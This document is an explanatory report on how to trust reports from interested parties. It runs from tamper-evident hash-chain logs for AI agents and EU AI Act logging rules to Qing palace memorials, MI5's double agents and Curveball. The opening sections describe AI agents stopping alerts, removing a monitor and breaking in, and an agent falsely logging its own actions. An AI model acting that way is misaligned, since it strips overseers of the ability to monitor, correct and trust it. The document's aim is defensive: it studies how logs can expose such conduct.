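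A deposit protects only the entries made before it. If the company makes one a day, a forger has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries before the custodian receives a value that depends on them. Frequent deposits need little storage, since a SHA-256 value is only 32 bytes. The forger must also be unable to change the custodian's files, because a forger who could replace 819 with 81 there would escape detection.

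### What a valid chain leaves open

A chain can be valid even if its entries are false. Suppose the agent writes its own log and enters "Keeps the monitor" while removing the monitor. The chain has then ended in 81 all along, so the company deposits 81 and every later check succeeds.

It also does not prove that every event is in the log. If nothing records the removal, the log has only four entries, with the values 52, 945, 977 and 166. The custodian receives 166, and every check succeeds again. Numbering the entries would not help, because they would run from 1 to 4 without a gap.

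To find an event that never entered the log, reviewers need a separate record, such as the message board METR used. For a coding agent, this could be a history of file changes. If a file changed and no logged tool call accounts for it, either the log is incomplete or another program changed the file.

A hash chain would probably have made little difference in October, because OpenAI has not described either group of agents as altering old log entries. The Sol agents left the findings in place but stopped the alerts, and the Astra agents removed the program's monitor, so the monitor could make no further entries. Test alerts and automatic termination address those problems more directly. Hash chains are more useful when someone disputes a log months later and the company that kept it has an interest in the outcome.

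### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act also sets minimum contents for the logs, including the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result.

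Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Providers are the companies that develop such a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

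Keeping transcripts for six months may not be long enough to investigate incidents that nobody notices at the time. Anthropic did not discover Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in until August, and under a six-month limit it might already have deleted the evidence.

The three articles do not require hash chains or an outside custodian. They leave the logs with the provider and the deployer, either of which could have reason to change them after an accident. The articles probably would not have applied to the October incidents either, because internal coding is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the Act largely exempts research and development before a system reaches the market.

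The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until those dates, companies can build these systems without the logging that Article 12 will require, unless another law or a customer's contract requires it.

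### Storage, privacy and confidentiality

Text is cheap to store. At about four bytes per token, a million-token transcript takes up 4 megabytes. If all 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic searched were that long, they would total 564 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Screen recordings and complete copies of every changed file need far more space. Reading the logs can cost much more than storing them, as METR's use of $400,000 worth of computing suggests.

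Privacy is a harder problem because EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have personal data erased, and append-only storage is designed to prevent erasure. The Sol agent was working with feedback that employees had written on Slack, so a full transcript of its session would probably contain their comments. A company can encrypt personal data before it enters the log and destroy the key when it has to erase the data. The encrypted text stays the same, so the hash chain remains valid, but nobody can read the text. However, whoever holds the keys can make evidence unreadable, so the company needs to keep the keys away from the team that runs the agent and log their destruction.

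Full logs can also contain passwords, unreleased code and customers' documents, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. A custodian who holds only hash values learns almost nothing about the contents. But if the company destroys its log, the custodian can prove only that a log existed and cannot restore it. An encrypted full copy would solve this, provided the company could not withhold the key.

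Sometimes an investigator needs to check only one entry, but with a simple chain, checking it against the last value means working through every entry that follows. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the company needs to supply only about 20 other hash values, because 2^20 is roughly a million. It can show that entry to a regulator and keep the rest confidential. The company still chooses which entry to show, so the regulator may need legal power to demand the others.

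## Reports to the throne in Qing China

A hash chain protects a report from later changes but cannot make it true. The emperors of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, constantly struggled to get true reports. They depended on provincial officials for news of harvests, taxes, crimes and disasters, and these officials were largely describing their own work. As their main remedy, the emperors had many officials write to them separately and in secret, and then compared the reports.

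### The ordinary route

A memorial was an official's written report or request to the emperor. An ordinary memorial from a province went first to the Office of Transmission in the capital and then to the Grand Secretariat, where clerks copied and summarised it and drafted a reply. Academia Sinica's *Secret/Private Memorial* lists the subjects of these memorials, including impeachments of officials, food supplies, murders and court judgments. An official accusing a powerful colleague therefore had to go through offices where the colleague might have friends. The World of Chinese's *Court Confidential* describes the system as cumbersome but very open. This openness helped protect documents, since it was hard for any one person to suppress something that several offices had copied.

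Officials also shaped reports long before the reports reached the capital. Shi Zhiqiang (2021), in *冤案何以产生*, reconstructs a murder case from Macheng County, Hubei, in the 1720s and 1730s. A villager named Tu Rusong was accused of killing his wife, who had disappeared. The case took six years, the verdict changed several times, and more than 20 officials took part in the hearings. Tu was about to be beheaded when his wife turned up alive.

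Shi found that the rules meant to hold judges responsible had made the error harder to correct. Magistrates defended their mistakes because they could lose their posts over them, and their superiors avoided responsibility by ordering new trials instead of hearing cases themselves. Magistrates also asked their superiors' opinion before writing the judgments that those superiors would review. Agreement between the levels was therefore little better evidence than a single opinion, and the emperor could not tell this from the finished report.

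### The emperor's private channel

The Kangxi Emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722, had certain officials slip private notes into the formal greetings they sent him. According to The World of Chinese, he first used the notes to check harvest reports and tax figures, which officials could easily exaggerate. Silas Wu's history of the system, *Communication and Imperial Control in China* (1970), begins in 1693, when Li Xu, who ran the imperial silk works in Suzhou, reported on local rain and rice prices. Kangxi told him to write again after the harvest and to keep his reports secret. Li worked for the emperor's household, not the provincial government, so he had no harvest figures of his own to defend.

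The notes developed into what historians call palace memorials. According to Liu (2017), in *具题与折奏之间*, Kangxi wanted to hear from more people and to prevent leaks. The sender had to write the memorial himself and could not show it even to a private secretary. A trusted servant then carried it to the palace, bypassing the ministries.

Secrecy made officials more candid but not impartial. When Kangxi grew worried about his heir, Yinreng, he asked selected officials to report the prince's misdeeds. They reported many, and he removed Yinreng from the succession. Some of the accusations may well have been true, but officials who had been asked for misdeeds were unlikely to report good conduct. Informants could also have their own favourites. After Yinreng's fall, Wang Hongxu, a minister who had long spied for Kangxi, supported another of the emperor's sons as heir.

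Kangxi's successor, the Yongzheng Emperor (reigned 1722 to 1735), allowed many more officials to send confidential memorials. The throne received about 2,500 of these in the last 13 years of Kangxi's reign and more than 25,000 in the 13 years of Yongzheng's. Yongzheng boasted of answering 60 memorials a day. Confidential memorials averaged only about five a day, so his figure must have included ordinary memorials or described his busiest days.

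The emperor's replies could be blunt. Beatrice Bartlett, in her history of the Qing court's inner council, quotes one in which he called an official "one of those mediocre provincial officials" appointed for want of anyone better. Such remarks gave officials a reason to work harder, but officials also learned from them what the emperor liked to hear.

### One memorial and its reply

A memorial from the autumn of 1860, when the system was well over a century old, shows how the exchange worked. British and French forces had occupied Beijing. The Xianfeng Emperor had fled to his summer capital at Jehol, more than 200 kilometres away, and left his brother Yixin, known as Prince Gong, to deal with them. After the two sides exchanged treaties, the British handed over the text of an edict that they wanted the emperor to issue.

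Harvard University's *Palace Memorial XF 10.9.17* (2021) sets out the parts of the memorial that Yixin and two colleagues sent about this demand. They began with the subject and the speed of delivery, 600 li (roughly 300 kilometres) a day, the fastest rate of the military post. Then they quoted what two other officials had told them in person about the British. They remarked that the British text was mostly empty words, and copied it out for the emperor to read.

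The emperor wrote his reply on the memorial itself, in the vermilion ink reserved for him. He asked whether the edict would serve only as evidence of the exchange or go out to all the provinces. If it was only evidence, he saw no harm in accepting it. The memorial then went back to its senders.

Xianfeng could judge the British text himself because the memorial included it. He had to trust Yixin for everything the British had said in conversation, and Yixin was relying on the two officials. A secret channel lets a report reach the emperor without anyone else reading it first, but the writer may still be repeating other people's accounts.

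This arrangement left the sender holding the emperor's handwritten orders, so the Qing court required him to return them. Academia Sinica's *Palace Memorial* credits Yongzheng with making this a rule and keeping the returned memorials in one of his palaces. Bartlett found that Yongzheng often sent his decisions to the provinces without keeping a copy, so the court had no copy of them until the originals came back. Later the clerks of the Grand Council, as the inner council came to be known, copied the memorials and recorded each one in a register as they handled it. Harvard University's *Entry in the Grand Council Record Book (Suishou dengji 隨手登記), DG 21.12.23* (2021) describes this register, which was a log in this report's sense. It could show that a memorial had arrived and what the court had done about it, but not whether the memorial was accurate.

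The copying soon led to the grand councillors reading the memorials, summarising them and proposing answers, much as the Grand Secretariat did with ordinary memorials. The emperors had set up the private channel to avoid such intermediaries.

### Comparing separate reports

Under Yongzheng, several officials in one province could write to the emperor without seeing each other's letters. If a governor described a good harvest while a general in the same province complained about the price of rice, the emperor could question both without revealing who had written what. The arrangement could also deter a governor from lying even when nobody had reported him, since he did not know what his colleagues were telling the palace.

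In 1786, after learning that granaries and treasuries in Zhejiang province were short, the Qianlong Emperor (reigned 1735 to 1796) sent a commission under the minister of revenue, Cao Wenzhi. He also told the province's education commissioner, Dou Guangnai, that he could not plead ignorance of the shortages, even though they were outside his duties. Miao Xinhao (2004), in *乾隆朝黃梅案中民意的塑造及其影響*, writes that Qianlong expected the two investigations to check each other. Dou reported that three counties, including Pingyang, had very large deficits.

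The commission disagreed with Dou, an education official, and so did Agui, a grand councillor whom Qianlong sent afterwards. Several senior officials now contradicted Dou, and Qianlong ordered his arrest. Dou had meanwhile gone to Pingyang and collected receipts from residents for money that the magistrate, Huang Mei, had extorted from them. When the receipts reached Qianlong, he changed his mind and punished Huang.

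Qianlong would have reached the wrong answer if he had gone only by the number and rank of the people who agreed. The second report was useful because it showed that the facts were in dispute. The receipts settled the dispute because the magistrate's own office had issued them when it took the money, before anyone had a reason to argue about them.

### The Gansu relief fraud

Officials in Gansu, a dry province in the northwest, invented droughts for years, and the emperor had no such dissenter there. Their reports were believable because the province had suffered real droughts. *Reconstruction of ancient drought in Northwest China and societal responses* (2024) concludes that the drought of 1759 caused the region's worst crop failure between 1730 and 1900. *清代旱涝灾害奏报刍议* (Wan, Sun and Zhang, 2023) describes the government's deadlines for reporting disasters and its rules for verifying them.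 But officials of the province asking for help did much of the verifying.

In 1774 the court let Gansu sell the status of student at the Imperial Academy for grain meant to fill the province's relief stores. Officials took silver instead and kept much of it. To explain why the stores were not filling up, they reported drought year after year and recorded the missing grain as relief for the hungry. The false reports supported each other, because anyone who noticed the missing grain would also find a record of where it had gone.

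Qianlong wondered early on how such a poor province had found so many buyers. He asked the governor-general, Le'erjin, who was responsible for the scheme and had an answer ready. In 1777 he sent senior officials to inspect the granaries, and they reported that the grain was there. According to later accounts, local officials had known about the visit and spread grain over raised boards to make the stores look full.

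Most of the people entitled to send palace memorials were involved in the fraud, so the memorials did not expose it. The court had abolished the separate post of governor of Gansu in 1764 and given its duties to the governor-general, which left one fewer senior official to contradict him. The provincial treasurer, Wang Danwang, organised the fraud. County magistrates knew that the grain did not exist, but they could not normally write to the emperor directly. Many had also taken a share, so they gained by keeping quiet, like the bribed engineer in Tirole's model.

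A rebellion in 1781 began to expose the fraud. Salar Muslims threatened the provincial capital, Lanzhou, and Qianlong sent commanders from outside the province. One of them, Heshen, mentioned rain when he entered Gansu. Agui, who was also directing the campaign, reported that days of heavy rain had delayed operations. Qianlong asked why a province whose officials complained of drought every year should suddenly have so much rain.

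The commanders were explaining the progress of a military campaign and had no stake in the relief accounts. They may have exaggerated the rain to excuse delays, but they had no reason to coordinate their story with the treasurer's. Their reports were therefore good corroboration that it had rained, but much weaker evidence of fraud, because a wet season in 1781 did not rule out droughts in earlier years.

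The rain led Qianlong to doubt the relief claims. He was also suspicious because Wang Tingzan, who had succeeded Wang Danwang as treasurer, offered a large sum of his own money for the army. Investigators from outside the province then examined the accounts and questioned the officials, who admitted that they had collected silver and reported relief they had never given. The court executed dozens of them.

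Li Chong, in *乾隆朝官員貪腐原因新探*, uses the case to argue that emperors relied too much on personal controls, such as audiences and palace memorials, which they had only a limited ability to exercise. The fraud lasted seven years, which supports this view. Qianlong had a secret channel, an official inspection and good reasons for doubt, but he learned the truth only after people in the province on other business happened to write about the weather.

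### The sorcery scare of 1768

Thirteen years before the fraud that officials hid in Gansu came to light, Qianlong's officials produced confessions to a crime that probably never happened. In 1768, rumours spread south of the Yangtze River that sorcerers were clipping men's queues, the long braids that Qing law required, to steal their souls. The historian Philip Kuhn reconstructed the events from the palace archives in *Soulstealers*. According to China Books Review (2024), Qianlong took personal charge of the investigation and feared that sedition lay behind the clipping. The queue was a sign of submission to the Manchu dynasty, so cutting one off could look like an act of rebellion.

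Some local magistrates had heard accusations of sorcery that spring, found the evidence poor and released the suspects. They had not told the Qianlong emperor, who learned of the scare that summer and accused provincial officials of hiding it. The officials reopened cases. According to The China Project's *The Emperor investigates soulstealing* (2020), Qianlong told them to root out the sorcerers by any means possible, and many people were tortured or died.

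Qianlong challenged reports that nothing was wrong, which taught his officials to find sorcerers. A governor who found none risked a charge of negligence, so it was much safer to send in confessions, which showed that he was loyal and busy. History News Network reports that officials eager to prove their loyalty used torture to obtain confessions of sorcery.

Torture also made the confessions nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that it makes 90% of guilty suspects confess and 80% of innocent ones. If 1% of the people arrested are guilty, the probability that someone who confesses is guilty is

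0.009 / (0.009 + 0.792) ≈ 1.1%,

which is hardly higher than before the interrogation. A hundred such confessions from different provinces would not be much better, even if the interrogators had never spoken to each other, because they all worked under the same pressure.

Ordinary people also made accusations, often against outsiders. Wandering Buddhist monks were among the main targets, which Kuhn linked to a common belief that religious men had supernatural powers, according to The China Project's *What an 18th-century sorcery scare tells us about imperial China*. Some of the physical evidence was also false. In Xiaoshan, a county in Zhejiang, a constable eventually admitted planting cut hair to incriminate a monk.

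Comparison did help in the end. Prisoners in Shandong had named ringleaders in other provinces, but officials there could not find them. The main suspects' stories changed or collapsed when grand councillors questioned them again in the capital, but by then people had already died in custody. A prisoner who invents details under torture can't make them true in another province, where someone may be able to check them.

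Qianlong called off the hunt that autumn without catching a mastermind, saying he did not want the search to burden the people. Tanii Toshihito, in *乾隆時代の一広域犯罪事件と国家の対応*, considers this a face-saving pretext. Tanii treats the queue-clipping as a real crime whose scattered perpetrators could hide among the huge numbers of people travelling through China. Kuhn found no sign of a sorcerers' conspiracy. Both could be partly right, since a few people may have cut off queues without belonging to any plot. The confessions don't settle the question, because officials would probably have obtained them either way.

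### Three spies and secret inspectors

The *Arthashastra*, an Indian treatise on statecraft that is roughly 2,000 years old, advises a king to believe a report when three spies who do not know one another agree. This rule guards against copying, but it would probably have failed in Gansu if the king had recruited his three spies from among the officials who shared the silver. They could have told the same story without knowing that the others were spies.

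In 1768 the rule could have failed even if the three messengers were honest strangers, if each passed on a confession that a frightened magistrate had extracted. People who never meet can still agree on a falsehood if they all know what the ruler expects. The *Arthashastra* makes this more likely by advising the king to dismiss or secretly punish spies whose reports often disagree, so a spy who has seen something the others missed is safer leaving it out. Dou Guangnai took the risk of disagreeing in Zhejiang and was nearly ruined before his receipts arrived.

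Kings of Joseon Korea (1392–1910) tried to bypass local officials by sending secret royal inspectors. An inspector was usually a young official of low or middle rank, who was less likely to have ties to the men he would examine. He could open his letter of appointment only after he had left the capital. He travelled through his assigned district in disguise and listened to the residents, then revealed himself at the magistrate's office, examined the records and reheard cases he thought unjust. In serious cases he could seal the storehouses and suspend the magistrate.

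A surprise visit would have tested Gansu's granaries much better than the inspection of 1777 did, because nobody would have had time to lay out the boards. Korea's kings sent secret inspectors on such visits, but only rarely. About 613 inspectors are known from the early 16th century to 1892, fewer than two a year for more than 300 counties. Even if each inspected several counties, a magistrate could expect to go years without a visit.

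Magistrates whom the inspectors had punished could retaliate through friends at court, as the scholar Jeong Yakyong found after his mission. From the late 17th century, political factions also used inspections to attack their rivals. Disguise kept magistrates from preparing for a visit, but it did not stop an inspector from deciding on his findings before he left the capital.

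## British double agents and the German service that believed them

During the Second World War, the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, received largely consistent reports from agents all over Britain. Nearly all these agents either worked for MI5, Britain's security service, or did not exist. A double agent is a spy who pretends to serve one service while another controls him. MI5 ran so many that, according to Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), it "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

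J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, headed the committee that decided what the agents could tell the Germans. He wrote the book in 1945 as an internal report, with access to the files, and later pressed for its publication, partly to restore public confidence in the secret services. This calls for some caution about the successes he claims, but he is also frank about mistakes and how close the system came to collapse.

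### How MI5 took over the network

After France fell in June 1940, ordinary travellers from the Continent could reach Britain only through Sweden or Portugal, which made spies easier to catch. The Abwehr wanted information for an invasion, so between September and November it landed more than 25 agents, mostly by parachute or small boat. It based their identity papers on details from an agent it trusted, code-named Snow. MI5 already controlled Snow, and the papers helped identify the new arrivals.

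MI5 could use a captured spy only if few people had seen the arrest, he had not yet contacted Germany, he agreed to cooperate and MI5 understood his code. Most did not meet these conditions. One who did, code-named Tate, exchanged radio messages with Hamburg from October 1940 until the day before the city fell in May 1945. The Germans made him a citizen by radio so that he could receive the Iron Cross. In all, they sent about £85,000 to support agents whom MI5 controlled.

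From January 1941, the Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX (a double cross), met every week to decide what the agents could report. An agent who ignored every important question would lose the Germans' trust, but a full answer could get people killed. The armed services therefore had representatives on the committee, and every message needed written approval.

### Garbo's invented network

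The most successful double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated Nazism. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he tried three times in 1941 to offer his services to the British, who turned him away. He then told German intelligence in Madrid that he was a pro-Nazi official about to travel to London. The Germans trained him in secret writing and told him to build a network of agents in Britain.

Pujol went to Lisbon instead. For nine months he wrote reports that appeared to come from Britain, using a guidebook, an old railway timetable and whatever he could find in libraries and bookshops. He claimed that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. He could not convert pence into shillings, so his invented sub-agents' expenses made little sense. The Germans missed these errors, which anyone who knew Britain well could have spotted.

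In early 1942, the British learned that the Germans were making elaborate preparations to intercept a Liverpool-to-Malta convoy that Pujol had invented. The British finally recognised his value and brought him to London in April, where MI5 gave him the code name Garbo and a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris.

By 1944 Pujol and Harris had invented 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow, an indiscreet American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist who led a group of fascists in Swansea. They wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words, and made up everything the Germans believed these observers had seen around the country. According to MI5's summary of the official history of British wartime intelligence, the Germans in Spain received so much from Garbo that they made no further attempt to infiltrate Britain.

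### How the reports stayed believable

Most of what the double agents reported was true. Masterman thought the Germans would believe a lie only if it followed a long run of accurate reports, so MI5 spent months or years building an agent's credibility before using him for a major deception. If the Germans asked about a factory in Wolverhampton, MI5 tried to send the agent there, or a substitute if he could not go. The report would then contain what a real spy could have seen, and an agent who had made the trip could answer questions about it if he later met his German handler in Lisbon.

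MI5 delayed some true reports until the Germans could no longer use them. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of Garbo's invented agents reported that a convoy had left the River Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 sent the report by airmail with a postmark from well before the landings. The Germans replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent". The postmark was good evidence that Garbo had known in time, and he could blame the delay on the post.

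The same operation created a problem in Liverpool, where another invented agent could have seen too much. MI5 gave him a long illness and then had Garbo report his death. It also placed an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, which must have looked to the Germans like an independent source. They sent their sympathy to the widow.

Invented agents had other advantages. If a report was wrong, Garbo could blame a careless sub-agent without damaging his own reputation. An invented agent also could not change sides or break down under questioning. Masterman came to prefer them for deception, although he generally thought agents who stayed close to the truth were best.

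MI5 could also mislead the Germans by combining true facts incorrectly. When V-2 rockets began falling on London in September 1944, the Germans could calculate when each one should have landed, but they needed agents to tell them where. The double agents reported real damage in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. If the Germans matched these times with their launches, they would conclude that the short rockets had hit the centre and would see no reason to increase the range. Over four weeks in early 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week, until it lay outside the London region. Masterman credits the deception for this shift, though he does not rule out other causes.

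### The messages of June 1944

By the spring of 1944, the Germans knew that the Allies would soon invade France. The Allies planned to land in Normandy but wanted the Germans to expect the main attack farther east in the Pas de Calais, the part of France closest to England. They also wanted the Germans to keep expecting it after the Normandy landings, so that German divisions would stay near Calais.

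The double agents therefore reported a large force in south-east England, the First US Army Group, under General George Patton. MI5 describes it as a "ghost" army of 11 non-existent divisions, but according to Masterman it at first combined the real US Third Army with an invented British one. When the real units later crossed to France, the Germans could confirm the agents' reports about them by questioning prisoners, which made the reports about the invented units more credible.

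On June 5, Garbo told his handlers in Madrid to listen for an urgent message at 3 a.m. on June 6. He planned to report that troops in a camp at Southampton had received embarkation kit, including vomit bags, and seemed about to leave for France. This was another true report sent too late, since the Germans would have had only a few hours before the first troops reached the beaches.

When Garbo tried to radio a warning at 3 a.m., the German operator was not listening. The landings began that morning, and the next day Garbo complained to Madrid, "I cannot accept excuses or negligence." The missed call improved his reputation because the Germans could see that he had tried to warn them and that they were at fault.

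On June 9, Garbo sent a long report on a meeting he claimed to have had with his agents, and asked Madrid to pass it urgently to the German High Command. He wrote that there had been 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the landings, when there had been about 50. None of Patton's units had fought in Normandy, so he concluded that those landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais. On June 11, Berlin told Madrid that it had confirmed all the past week's reports from Garbo's network "without exception". Some of this confirmation may have come from Brutus, another double agent who reported the same false army.

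Masterman links the June 9 message to several troop movements. Immediately afterwards, the Germans ordered an armoured division near Paris to the Somme and moved another from Turnhout to Ghent, which brought both closer to the Pas de Calais. They also recalled an infantry division that had orders to move, presumably towards Normandy.

Estimates differ on how many divisions the deception held back. Masterman counts seven that stayed in the Pas de Calais for two weeks when the Allies had expected them to go to the Cherbourg area. He also cites newspaper reports that the German general Alfred Jodl put the number kept there at 15. MI5 gives 21 for July and August. The larger figures probably include divisions that would have guarded the Calais coast anyway, so seven is likely closer to the number the deception held back.

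It is harder to say how much of this was due to the June 9 message. The official history, as MI5 quotes it, judges that the divisions' intervention "really might have tipped the balance" in Normandy, but that doesn't explain why they stayed away. Hitler had long thought the Pas de Calais the most likely target, and a captured map shows that the Germans already believed the false army was real by May 15. According to telephone records that Masterman cites, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel refused the Seventh Army reinforcements on June 9 because the High Command expected another big landing farther up the coast. MI5 instead says that Rommel proposed sending divisions to Normandy and Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt overruled him. Jodl also said that divisions were kept near Calais partly to protect V-weapon sites.

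The Allies supported the agents with false radio traffic and dummy landing craft, and Masterman thought it pointless to ask which part of the plan had contributed most. The June 9 message probably strengthened a belief that months of earlier reports had helped create. Some of the divisions might have stayed near Calais even without it.

### Why the German checks failed

The Germans could photograph Britain from the air, question prisoners, intercept radio traffic and read British newspapers. None of these sources could easily show whether an agent in London was free, and most of the agents who might have checked on him were also controlled by MI5.

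The Germans even used double agents to look after one another. In September 1940, they asked Snow to help a newly landed parachutist, code-named Summer, whom MI5 had already caught. Snow reported that his assistant, Biscuit, who also worked for MI5, had met Summer and nursed him through an illness. In January 1941, Summer nearly strangled his guard and fled on a motorcycle with a canoe tied to it, hoping to cross the North Sea. MI5 recaptured him but could not use him again. Snow then told the Germans that Summer had come under police suspicion and run away, leaving his radio at Cambridge station, and the Germans asked Biscuit to collect it. Their three sources on Summer were Snow, Biscuit and Summer himself, all controlled by MI5.

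Wrong predictions did not expose the double agents either, because an honest agent could make the same mistakes. MI5's agents often reported preparations for an invasion of Norway that never came. At first MI5 expected such reports to discredit the agents, but the Germans assumed that the Allies had changed their plans or fooled the agents with dummy landing craft.

This was not an unreasonable conclusion. Suppose that the Germans thought there was a 5% chance that an agent was under British control. A controlled agent would certainly send the false report, and an honest one would have an 80% chance of being fooled and sending it too. After the invasion failed to happen, the probability that he was under control would be

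0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 6%.

Even five such false alarms would raise it only to about 14%. The Germans needed evidence that would look different if the agent were honest, such as a report from someone who had seen MI5 arrest him.

The double agents' German handlers also had reasons not to look for deception. Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run an agent, and his prestige, and presumably his income, depended on how good that agent seemed. If Berlin doubted an agent, his handler was usually his strongest defender. Handlers also preferred agents they had found themselves. They rarely recruited the promising candidates MI5 put in their way, but went on believing in much poorer agents of their own.

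MI5 once deliberately ran a double agent so badly that the Germans should have realised he was under British control. It wanted to give them a false picture of British methods, so that they would trust the other agents more. The experiment failed because the Germans continued to think he was genuine.

Garbo's medal shows how committed a handler could become. His handlers in Madrid had told him that he would receive the Iron Cross, but his Spanish nationality was an obstacle. In December 1944, the same month that the British gave him a medal, the handlers warned Berlin that withholding the Iron Cross would badly affect him and his organisation. They suggested retrospectively making him a member of the Blue Division, a unit of Spanish volunteers who had fought for Germany.

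Late in 1943, the Germans may have been told that some of their agents in Britain were working for the British. Britain sent home a group of internees, at least one of whom had belonged to a secret signalling system between prison camps. MI5 investigated and thought it almost certain that the truth about the double agent Jeff had reached Germany, and highly likely that Tate's case was compromised as well. Nothing suggested that the Germans had acted on the information. Masterman did not know whether the reports had reached anyone in authority, but thought that if they had, the Germans had probably only half believed them.

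British case officers could become attached to their agents too. MI5 tried to limit the damage by controlling all agents centrally and sometimes sacrificing one agent's interests to protect the whole system, despite his case officer's objections.

### What the British could see

British codebreakers were reading the Abwehr's radio messages, which gave the British an independent check that the Germans lacked. The messages showed that the agents' reports were reaching Berlin and that the Germans believed them. Masterman, writing when the codebreaking was still secret, refers only to "secret sources".

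Intercepted messages were especially useful in the case of Brutus, a Polish officer who had led a secret network in occupied France. The Germans had captured him and staged his escape so that he could spy for them in Britain. MI5 came to trust him but feared that the Germans would expect him to return to the Allied side. If they did, they could assume his reports were false and use them to work out where the invasion was really going. The intercepts showed that the Germans trusted him, and in January 1944 the British decided to use him in the deception.

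The messages also revealed that the double agents had a competitor, Ostro, a fabricator in the Iberian Peninsula who was selling the Germans reports from invented agents in England. His information was nearly all false, but the British worried that he might name the correct landing area by luck. During the flying-bomb attacks of 1944, they mapped the impacts he reported and adjusted their own agents' reports to compensate for his errors.

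For much of the war, MI5 assumed that Germany also had agents in Britain whom MI5 did not control, and that they could check the double agents' reports. Masterman later thought that this assumption had made MI5 too cautious and that it could have sent more false information sooner.

MI5 could read the Abwehr's messages, but this could not stop someone who knew about its double agents from exposing them. Johann Jebsen, an Abwehr officer code-named Artist, was secretly helping the British and had passed them enough details to identify Garbo. In February 1944, Garbo's case officer advised against using Garbo in the deception in case Jebsen betrayed it. In early May, the Germans tricked Jebsen into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany. MI5 had to stop using several agents connected with him, but the invasion began before the Germans had worked out what he knew.

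An Abwehr officer who defected to Britain could have caused similar damage by trying to help. The Germans would assume he had named their agents and expect the British to arrest them. If the agents kept sending reports, the Germans would know the British controlled them. According to the National Archives' description of one of the Garbo files, such defections still threatened the network after the invasion, and Harris drew up contingency plans.

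### Tests for double agents

*Observations on the Double Agent*, a once-secret CIA article by Begoum, lists four questions for a service considering whether to use another service's agent against that service. Has he disclosed everything, including earlier work for other services and any hidden way of contacting them? Can he keep his access and cope with the strain? Does his original service trust him? Can his new service control his communications in both directions?

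MI5 could answer all four questions fairly well for its best agents. It questioned captured spies about their whole lives and controlled what they sent. It judged the Germans' trust partly from how much they paid and which ciphers they supplied. In 1943 the Germans gave Garbo a cipher that some of their own stations were using.

Begoum also advises services to test an agent throughout an operation, by methods such as lie-detector tests, surveillance, checks of his leads and technical examination of his documents and equipment. The Germans could not follow Garbo around London or question his sub-agents in Glasgow. They could have insisted on meeting a sub-agent in Lisbon, although MI5 might have found someone to play the part.

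Rereading the file would have been easier. Begoum recommends doing this periodically, because later information can reveal facts that people missed or misunderstood at the time. The litre of wine and the impossible expenses were already in the Germans' records, where someone who knew Britain and had no stake in Garbo's success could have noticed them.

An agent's accuracy is a weaker test. Begoum warns that the Soviet services were willing to give up valuable true information to make a double agent convincing. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) reports that in the 1980s the KGB sent Aleksandr Zhomov to the CIA as a false volunteer, as part of a disinformation campaign to protect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for the KGB.

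In 1987, the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected and said that Havana controlled most of the CIA's Cuban agents. If he was right, the CIA was in much the same position as the Abwehr. If Havana controlled 80% of the agents, for example, the chance that three picked at random all worked for Havana would be about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%), so comparing their reports would often mean comparing three versions of Havana's story.

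Aspillaga's claim also needed checking, because a false defector could destroy a genuine network by denouncing its members. The CIA could search its files for information that had seriously harmed the Cuban government. An agent who had provided it was more likely to be genuine, though Havana might have accepted that harm to protect its other double agents.

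## Curveball and the Iraqi weapons reports

Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The laboratories did not exist. Curveball was a fabricator, a source who invents information for gain, and was not working for a hostile service as the double agents in wartime Britain were. The CIA later suspected that he had wanted permanent asylum.

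In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, mainly on the basis of Curveball's claims. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claims to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, weeks before the US invaded Iraq. *Case Study* (2005), by the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission), traces how the claims reached the Estimate and Powell's speech even though the CIA had never questioned Curveball.

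### From Munich to Washington

*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) identifies Curveball as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion, he claimed that Iraq had built seven mobile units, three of which had begun production. He also gave six locations and named key engineers.

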